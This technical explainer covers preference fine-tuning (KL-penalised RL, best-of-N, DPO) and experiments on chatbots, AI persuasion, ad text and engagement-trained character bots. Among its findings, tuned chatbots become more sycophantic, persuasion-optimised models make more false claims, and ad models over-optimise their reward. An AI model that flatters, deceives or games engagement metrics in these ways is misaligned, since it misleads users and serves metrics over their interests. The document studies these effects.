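$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the generator writes a text, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty from the score. The program then adjusts the generator to make the text more likely if the remaining score is higher than expected, and less likely if it is lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this, also limits the size of each update.

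We can work out what this training aims for without running it. First, combine the reward and the penalty in one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to get a new distribution:

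$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

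With $\beta = 1$, the products for the three subject lines are $0.5 \times 1 = 0.50$, $0.3 \times 2.72 = 0.82$ and $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives target probabilities of 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C.

At these probabilities, the reward minus the penalty is 1.03 for every line, so training no longer shifts probability from one line to another. C has the highest reward, but its probability has risen so far above 0.2 that the penalty cancels its advantage. A generator that always wrote C would get $2 - \log 5 = 0.39$, less than the 0.7 for leaving the model unchanged.

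A smaller $\beta$ allows more change. With $\beta = 0.5$ the target probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and with $\beta = 5$ they are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the target as halving $\beta$, so the scale of the reward model's scores matters, whereas best-of-N depends only on their order.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the Bayesian account of prompting, which has a similar form, the evidence raises the probability of tasks that explain the examples. The reward instead raises or lowers the probability of individual texts according to how well they score, so a line can become more likely without resembling lines that did well before.

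If the original model gives a text a probability of zero, though, training leaves it at zero. If C had started at 0.001, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.399, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise C only to 0.004. A smaller $\beta$ would raise C's target probability further, but the program can find C's reward only if the generator writes C at least occasionally during training.

### How close best-of-N comes to the target

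The table compares the three subject lines. Average reward measures the benefit, and KL divergence measures the distance from the original model.

| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| SFT on winners, less consistent readers | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-2, or SFT on consistent winners | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
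| Penalised target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

For a given KL divergence, a penalised target with a suitable $\beta$ has the highest average reward any policy can reach. That maximum is 1.13 at the KL divergence of best-of-2 and 1.66 at that of best-of-5. Best-of-N is within 2% of the maximum in both cases, without calculating the target.

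Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the KL divergence per token between the two distributions approaches zero as texts get longer. They assume that each step depends only on the previous one and that the reward is a sum over neighbouring steps. The number of candidates must also grow exponentially with the length of the text, so the approach is impractical for long documents.

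A variation of best-of-N can approach the target itself as $N$ grows. It picks one of the $N$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always showing the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the gap to the target shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With $N = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the selection probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so this method gives the same probabilities as SFT on the less consistent winners.

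### Direct preference optimisation

DPO aims at the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to calculate for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

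$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the generator $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

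In the subject-line example, C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.53 at the target, and A's falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.97 and −1.03, a difference of 2, so the formula gives C an 88% chance of beating A, as it should. If readers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the data contain enough tests of all three lines, the DPO loss is lowest at the target probabilities of 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C.

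Each training step makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected text. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected text higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

They also tested several methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with one written by a person. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 61% of the time and those from reinforcement learning 57% of the time. SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the model all these methods started from. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the preferences came from paid raters, so these results don't show how the methods would compare on clicks.

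DPO assumes that both texts in each pair come from the original generator. Company data often break this assumption. At Nextdoor, for example, a rule produced one of the two texts. When the model that generated the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred texts and using the resulting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### What DPO leaves open

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a different three-text example to show how SFT and DPO differ. The only data are one comparison, in which text 1 beat text 2, so text 3 has not been compared with anything. For each method, the table shows a policy that reduces the loss to zero.

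| Policy | Text 1 (chosen) | Text 2 (rejected) | Text 3 (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After SFT | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| After DPO (one possibility) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

DPO can make the chosen text less likely than before, because it only has to make the rejected text vanishingly unlikely compared with the chosen one, whereas SFT has to give the chosen text a probability of 1. In experiments with small code-writing models, Yin and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected programs. The lost probability went to the text that was already most likely before DPO.

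Whether this helps depends on the quality of text 3. Yin and colleagues argue that SFT is enough when the chosen answer is already as good as possible, such as a program that passes every test. When better answers may exist, as when the goal is a fast program, they expect SFT followed by DPO to work best because it lets the model explore.

Their results support the first claim better than the second. On correctness, SFT alone did at least as well as SFT followed by DPO for all six models. On speed, adding DPO increased the number of problems with a correct and efficient solution for four models, but by only one or two problems out of 500. It reduced the number by 13 for one of the other two models.

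Subject lines resemble the second case, since nobody knows the best possible line. But the comparison data contain no evidence that text 3 is good. If the generator's most likely output is a tidy advertising phrase of the kind Nextdoor's users ignored, DPO could make it more common. Reinforcement learning partly protects against this because the reward model scores whatever the generator writes, including texts nobody has compared.

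SFT also benefited in these experiments because its training examples were picked from more candidates than A/B tests usually provide. Yin and colleagues had about 27 correct programs per problem and used the fastest as the training example for speed. The winning subject line in an A/B test has usually been compared with only one other.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example of using these methods in sequence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts for which labelers had written good answers. Labelers ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that needed no labels, with a penalty for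 drifting from the SFT model.

Labelers then compared the results and liked the models trained with reinforcement learning most, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. In direct comparisons between the largest models, they chose InstructGPT's answer over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time and over few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time, so the prompt closed less than half of the gap.

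The few-shot prompt could probably have been better. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. URIAL later came much closer to fine-tuned models, at least on first answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because that stage started from the SFT model and added rankings for 33,000 prompts.

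The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of labelers from its training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the model could not have been much more accurate. Nextdoor's reward model was about as accurate, but it predicted the clicks of a few hundred people per subject line instead of individual judgments.

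### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

All four methods are still in use, often in combination. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (October 2026) call penalised reinforcement learning and best-of-N two of the most popular techniques. Huang and colleagues say best-of-N is widely used throughout the fine-tuning of frontier models, citing reports by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Türkoğlu presents SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO as the main ways to adapt a pretrained model to instructions and preferences. DPO's appeal is mostly practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. The largest companies publish few details about their newest models, so it is hard to say how much each method contributes.

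Much recent reinforcement learning doesn't use preference data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, learned mathematics using rules that checked its final answers. Türkoğlu reports that the version trained this way without initial supervised fine-tuning improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition maths test. No rule can check whether people will open an email, so training for engagement still requires scores from readers or a reward model.

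Nextdoor's and Meta's marketing systems, described earlier, kept the generator fixed, while *PushGen* and the 2025 ad-writing system also trained it. A company that rents its generator may have to rely on selection if the provider doesn't offer DPO or reinforcement learning. Selection requires little extra generation for subject lines, which need only one choice per post. A chatbot would have to generate extra candidates for every message, which makes training the generator more attractive.

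## Do people respond better to a fine-tuned model than to a prompted one?

Training a model on preference data changes its weights and gives it information about people that it may not have had. If the trained model gets a better response than a prompted one, either change could be the reason. An experiment would have to give both models the same information to separate the two effects. Large experiments on chatbots, political persuasion and Facebook advertising have measured how real people respond, but none does exactly this.

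### Four chatbots compared

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained new models on those ratings. They invited the same people back in 2025 to try the new models, and 530 people from 52 countries took part.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on general preference data. For pooled tuning, the researchers trained a copy of it with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. For personalised tuning, they used a version of DPO that also learns ten vectors for each person, which the software puts before that person's messages. For personalised prompting, they left a Llama model unchanged and described the participant in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.

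Participants had conversations about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw all four answers side by side and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. (The payment was hypothetical.)

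| Model | Picked after first answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 306 characters |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

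The models rank in the same order on every measure, but the differences are modest. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the rankings that a participant would prefer personalised tuning to the generic model 59% of the time and to personalised prompting 65% of the time.

Most of the gain came from pooled tuning. Adding the personal vectors raised ratings by another 1.5 points, but its effect on first choices was borderline, and its effect on which model topped the final rankings was not significant. The tuned models' advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing, a topic PRISM participants had not been asked to discuss, as for other topics.

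The test conditions favoured fine-tuning, because some of the training data came from the people who later judged the results. But a company that trains on its own users' reactions has the same advantage.

### The effect of length

Every system prompt set a target length of around 50 words, or roughly 300 characters. On average, the tuned models' answers were longer than that and the prompted models' answers were shorter.

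Participants liked longer answers. Each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen after the first message. The prompted models' answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which by itself would multiply their odds by

$$1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$$

The measured figure for prompting was 0.80, so length could explain nearly all of its penalty. The same calculation gives 1.25 for the tuned models' extra 49 characters, compared with measured figures of 1.31 for pooled tuning and 1.46 for personalised tuning.

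The researchers' own adjustment for length gave similar results. The advantage of pooled tuning shrank considerably, and the disadvantage of prompting was no longer significant in choices and rankings. Personalised tuning kept a significant advantage on every measure they adjusted.

Removing the effect of length may not be right, since a longer answer may contain more useful information, and learning that people want longer answers is a legitimate use of preference data. But a prompt can also ask for longer answers. Asking for 60 words instead of 50 might have given the untuned models much of the benefit, and the experiment didn't test this.

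### User profiles instead of demonstrations

The experiment didn't test few-shot prompting, because the prompts contained no examples of good answers. Some participants got a model whose prompt listed only demographic facts about them, such as age, gender and employment. For the others, the prompt also included their own description of how an AI should behave and a profile written by GPT-4o, based on their 2023 conversations and the answers they had chosen and rejected.

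The fuller prompt therefore drew on preference data, but the summary left out much of it. One profile describes a retired man who values teamwork and likes factual, well-structured answers. This barely helps a model decide which of two factual, well-structured answers he would prefer.

Conversations averaged a rating of 59 with the fuller profile, 52 with demographics alone and 65 with personalised tuning. The generic model's average must have been about 59, so the fuller profile seems to have made no difference to ratings and the demographic facts seem to have lowered them. But different participants saw the two kinds of prompt, and the two groups picked the prompted model about equally often after the first answer.

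Kirk and colleagues caution that their models were small and their prompts weren't optimised. The tuned models had 8 billion parameters, and the prompted ones had either 8 billion or 70 billion. The odds of participants picking the prompted model's first answer were 30% lower with the 70-billion-parameter version than with the smaller one. Even so, a current commercial model would probably make better use of a user profile than either prompted model did, so the result is weak evidence against prompting such a model.

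Personalised tuning is also closer to prompting than it sounds. The ten vectors are a soft prompt, like the ones in the coin experiments, and the changed weights are the same for everyone, so the personal information still reaches the model through its input. Training fitted the vectors to the person's choices, whereas GPT-4o wrote the profile in words.

### What people preferred and what they did

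Participants said both tuned models were more engaging than the generic one, but their behaviour reflected this only for the personalised model. After seeing the opening answers, they were slightly more likely to talk to that model first, and they wrote more to it. Pooled tuning and prompting made no detectable difference to either measure.

Participants often preferred one model but gave the most attention to another. Ratings and subscription prices agreed on the top model 72% of the time, but measures of preference and measures of behaviour agreed only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

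Pooled tuning clearly made the chatbot more popular without making people write more to it, which matters for a company that wants longer conversations but trains on ratings. The set-up was artificial, though, because people had four chats open at once and had to use them for a minimum time. The experiment also didn't measure whether people would come back.

Fine-tuning also changed how the models wrote. GPT-5.4 scored their messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the untuned ones on sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity.

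Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more specificity, sycophancy or relationship-seeking, even after adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the change in each trait gives 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest the tuned models did better mostly because their answers were more concrete, and partly because their answers were more flattering.

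### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the four real conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking.

| Who did the ranking | Same favourite as the participant |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
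| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were by comparing each person's ratings with their own ranking. GPT-4o's accuracy was far below that level. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model it saw as the best 45% of the time, and the last one only 7% of the time.

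Averaged over all participants, the simulation still came close to the real ranking of the four models. Random position effects cancel out when each model appears equally often in each position. A company might therefore use simulated users to discard a clearly worse model, but they would be a poor source of data on individual preferences. The simulated users also flattered more than real users, wrote more polished messages and talked about a narrower range of topics.

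### Separate effects on persuasion

In *PRISM-X*, the tuned models differed from the others in several ways at once. Research on political persuasion has tested some of the techniques separately. These studies measure changes in opinion rather than clicks or chat length, but opinion change also depends on how people react.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each technique added to the models' persuasive effect.

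| Technique | Weights of the model that wrote the replies | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | Unchanged | +2.29 |
| SFT on successful conversations, two Llama models | Changed | +0.26, not significant |
| Reward model picks each reply, same Llama models | Unchanged | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, models tuned by their developers | Unchanged | +0.63 |

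With the basic prompt, which only told it to be as persuasive as it could, the model moved opinions by 8.34 points. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60. Some strategies with good support in research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. The choice of instruction can therefore make a large difference, but it took an experiment to find out which one worked.

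Supervised fine-tuning alone didn't make the Llama models significantly more persuasive. The team trained them on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from earlier in the project. This did change the models' behaviour, raising the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points.

Part of the reason may be that one person's change of opinion reveals little about the quality of a conversation. Some people change their minds easily, and others don't move whatever the model writes. Suppose that conversations differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that people's reactions to equally good conversations vary with a standard deviation of 20. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the tenth of conversations with the largest measured changes would be better than average by only

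$$1.75 \times \frac{2^2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

The numbers are invented, but they show that apparent successes can be mostly ordinary conversations with persuadable people. A model that imitated those conversations perfectly would hardly improve.

A reward model learns from the same noisy data, but it can use failures as well as successes. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Adding SFT brought no significant further benefit.

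The reward model only selected replies, and the Llama model's weights stayed the same. The paper still counts this technique as a form of post-training, and its summary credits post-training with gains of up to 51%, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that fine-tuning the model that writes the replies works.

Some of the gain in the experiment may have come from GPT-4o's greater capability rather than the outcome data. It was a more capable model than the smaller Llama and might have picked better replies even without training on the conversations. The experiment didn't include an untrained judge to test this. Nextdoor's prompted judge did very badly at a similar task, which makes it less likely that capability explains the full gain but doesn't rule it out.

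Selecting replies with a reward model added much less for models that their developers had already tuned extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Lake and colleagues' finding that chat models vary less than base models fits this explanation. For a company using a commercial model, the better prompt would have had more than three times the effect of the reward model.

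The developer's own training can affect people's responses more than later fine-tuning or prompting does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Changing the weights can therefore have a large effect, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or what data it used.

As in *PRISM-X*, personalisation had little effect. Giving models information about the participant, through the prompt, SFT or the reward model, added 0.43 points on average.

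Accuracy often got worse as persuasion improved. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Using the reward model to select replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The reward was based on change of opinion, so it didn't penalise false claims that the listener believed.

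### Prompted models against expert persuaders

Later experiments show that prompting alone can make a model more persuasive than elite debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

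The six models on the AI side were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers gave them a system prompt with the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, but didn't train them for persuasion or use a reward model to pick their replies.

Although these models were only prompted to persuade, their developers had already fine-tuned them heavily. The strategy in the prompt also came from measuring thousands of people's reactions, which is another use of outcome data to choose a prompt, as in the earlier examples of prompt optimisation. Still, the models beat experts at a task where success depends on how people react, and nobody had changed their weights to make them more persuasive.

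A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what a donation would achieve, increased donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

Much of the models' advantage came from the length of their replies. These averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters writing to the same audience took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

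That limit was hard to set with a prompt because models often wrote more or fewer words than asked, so the researchers changed the target every day to correct the running average. For example, if half of the messages had averaged 60 words and the goal was 51, the prompt for the other half would ask for 42. In *PRISM-X*, models given the same word limit also wrote responses of different lengths, and participants' preferences partly followed those differences.

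The restricted AI was less persuasive, but its conversations were about as long, at 6.4 turns compared with 6.5. A technique that makes an AI more persuasive may therefore not make conversations longer, so a company needs to measure the outcome it wants.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect.

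These experiments did not test a fine-tuned model. Prompted models can do very well, but training them on the same outcomes might have made them even better.

### Click data in Facebook advertising

Meta has compared two fine-tuned models, only one of which learned from clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes this A/B test, run for Meta's Text Generation tool, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Both models were based on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

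Meta trained the control model with SFT on examples of rewritten ads. Contractors and a larger language model produced the rewrites by following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". The examples showed good style but included no click data. To make the other model, AdLlama, Meta trained the control model further on clicks.

The click data came from advertisers who had already tried several texts for the same ad. Jiang and colleagues compared versions that had the same image, title and target audience, each with at least 2,000 views, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on about 7 million such pairs, then used PPO to train the generator on the reward model's scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They also penalized length because the model had started writing overly long ads. Pooled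 tuning in *PRISM-X* had no length penalty, and its answers got longer.

The reward model picked the preferred text only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. As with Upworthy, noise in the clicks probably explains some of the low accuracy. If two texts had true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and 2,000 views each, the better one would come out ahead only about 71% of the time. The pairs also didn't come from randomised tests. Facebook's software adjusts the delivery of each version while an ad is running, so a text may have done well partly because of who saw it.

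Training for too long made the ads repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward model's score kept rising, another case of over-optimisation. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to choose an earlier version of the generator.

In the ten-week A/B test in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the benefit was probably real but its size is uncertain. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives a larger increase of about 13%.

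Part of the 6.7% gain may have come from advertisers creating more versions of their text, rather than from better wording. Advertisers decide which suggestions to use and can edit them first. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations for about the same number of ads. This gave Facebook's software more versions to choose from, which can raise clicks in the same way as a larger $N$ in best-of-N sampling. That is still a benefit of the new model for Meta and its advertisers, but it means the 6.7% doesn't measure only how well AdLlama writes.

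Clicks are also only a proxy for sales, which most advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal.

### Weights or outcome data?

Both Facebook models were fine-tuned, so the 6.7% gain came from adding click results and a method that could learn from them, not simply from using fine-tuning instead of prompting. The test can't separate the effect of the click results from that of the method, and it doesn't show how a well-prompted model would have done.

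The four comparisons below differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | Did the writer's weights differ? | Who had the outcome data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tuning and the generic chatbot | Yes | Only the tuned model | Tuned model preferred |
| Llama with and without SFT on persuasive conversations | Yes | Only the tuned model | No significant difference |
| Llama with and without a reward model to pick replies | No | Only the reward model | More persuasive with selection |
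| AdLlama and the imitation model | Yes, and both were fine-tuned | Only AdLlama | More clicks with AdLlama |

The reward model in the persuasion experiments is the best evidence that outcome data can help without any change to the generator, although the experiments had no condition with an untrained judge. The SFT result shows that changing a model's weights isn't enough, even when the training examples come from conversations that seemed to work.

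*PRISM-X* comes closest to showing a benefit from changing the weights, since its fuller prompts also drew on participants' past choices and still did worse than tuning. But each of those prompts summarized one person's choices, while pooled tuning used everyone's original ratings. The tuned models may have done better because they had more information, because training made better use of it, or because they wrote longer answers.

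None of these experiments put past results in the prompt as demonstrations. The closest test is still Jung and An's Upworthy work, where examples helped a prompted model but fine-tuned models predicted clicks more accurately. The models in that test chose between finished headlines. To test new text, researchers would give a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy of it the same click results and length limit, then show their output to the same audience.

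## What happens when a chatbot is trained on engagement again and again?

The experiments in the previous section trained a model and then tested it. A company with a live chatbot can repeat this many times, because users' reactions to their conversations with each version can help train the next version. Chai, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, published results from the start of such a cycle in 2023. Meta published results from fifteen rounds in 2026.

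### Chai's reward model

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They used users' reactions to train a small reward model, not the generator. The reward model picked the best of four replies at every turn.

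Chai labeled replies by what users did in the app. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting afterwards, another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third only if both were true. The team trained a reward model on each label and, over 30 days, compared the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
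|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The margins of error for returning users are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real, but the difference between the last two may be due to chance. The paper's abstract links a 70% increase in conversation length to a retention gain of more than 30%, but the system with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

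Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added about 5. Choosing among 16 replies instead of 4 also lengthened conversations, by almost 14%, but generating the extra replies takes more compute and can delay the response. Adding a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter.

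Irvine and colleagues planned next to alternate between retraining the generator and the reward model on the latest conversations. Meta's project did much the same on a larger scale.

### Meta's fifteen versions

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. A typical round after the launch went as follows:

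1. Collect conversations with the current version, filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and limit any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Ask trained annotators which of two replies is more engaging.
3. Train reward models on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Generate several replies to recent messages and keep the best one if its score is high enough. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 on these replies and other data with SFT.
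5. Apply DPO with a small set of pairs, mainly to fix problems with safety and style.
6. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.
7. Check the result offline, then run a seven-day A/B test against the version in use.

The main training signal was therefore the annotators' opinion of which reply was more engaging. User behavior mattered mostly in the last step, where it showed whether the new version had worked.

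Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days user $i$ was active, and $S_i$ is that user's total activity during the test, such as the number of messages sent. $A_i$ is 1 if the user was active at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth covers everyone in the group, but depth can be misleading because it is an average over active users only. If a bad version drives away people who would have sent a single message, the average among those who stay goes up.

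The table shows the A/B results for the eight public releases. The last two columns give the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same message.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
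| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight releases gained in breadth, seven gained in depth, and six gained in both. Both gains were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. If every gain lasted and compounded, the total would be about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. That assumption is generous, since each test ran for only a week and users may have been reacting partly to the novelty.

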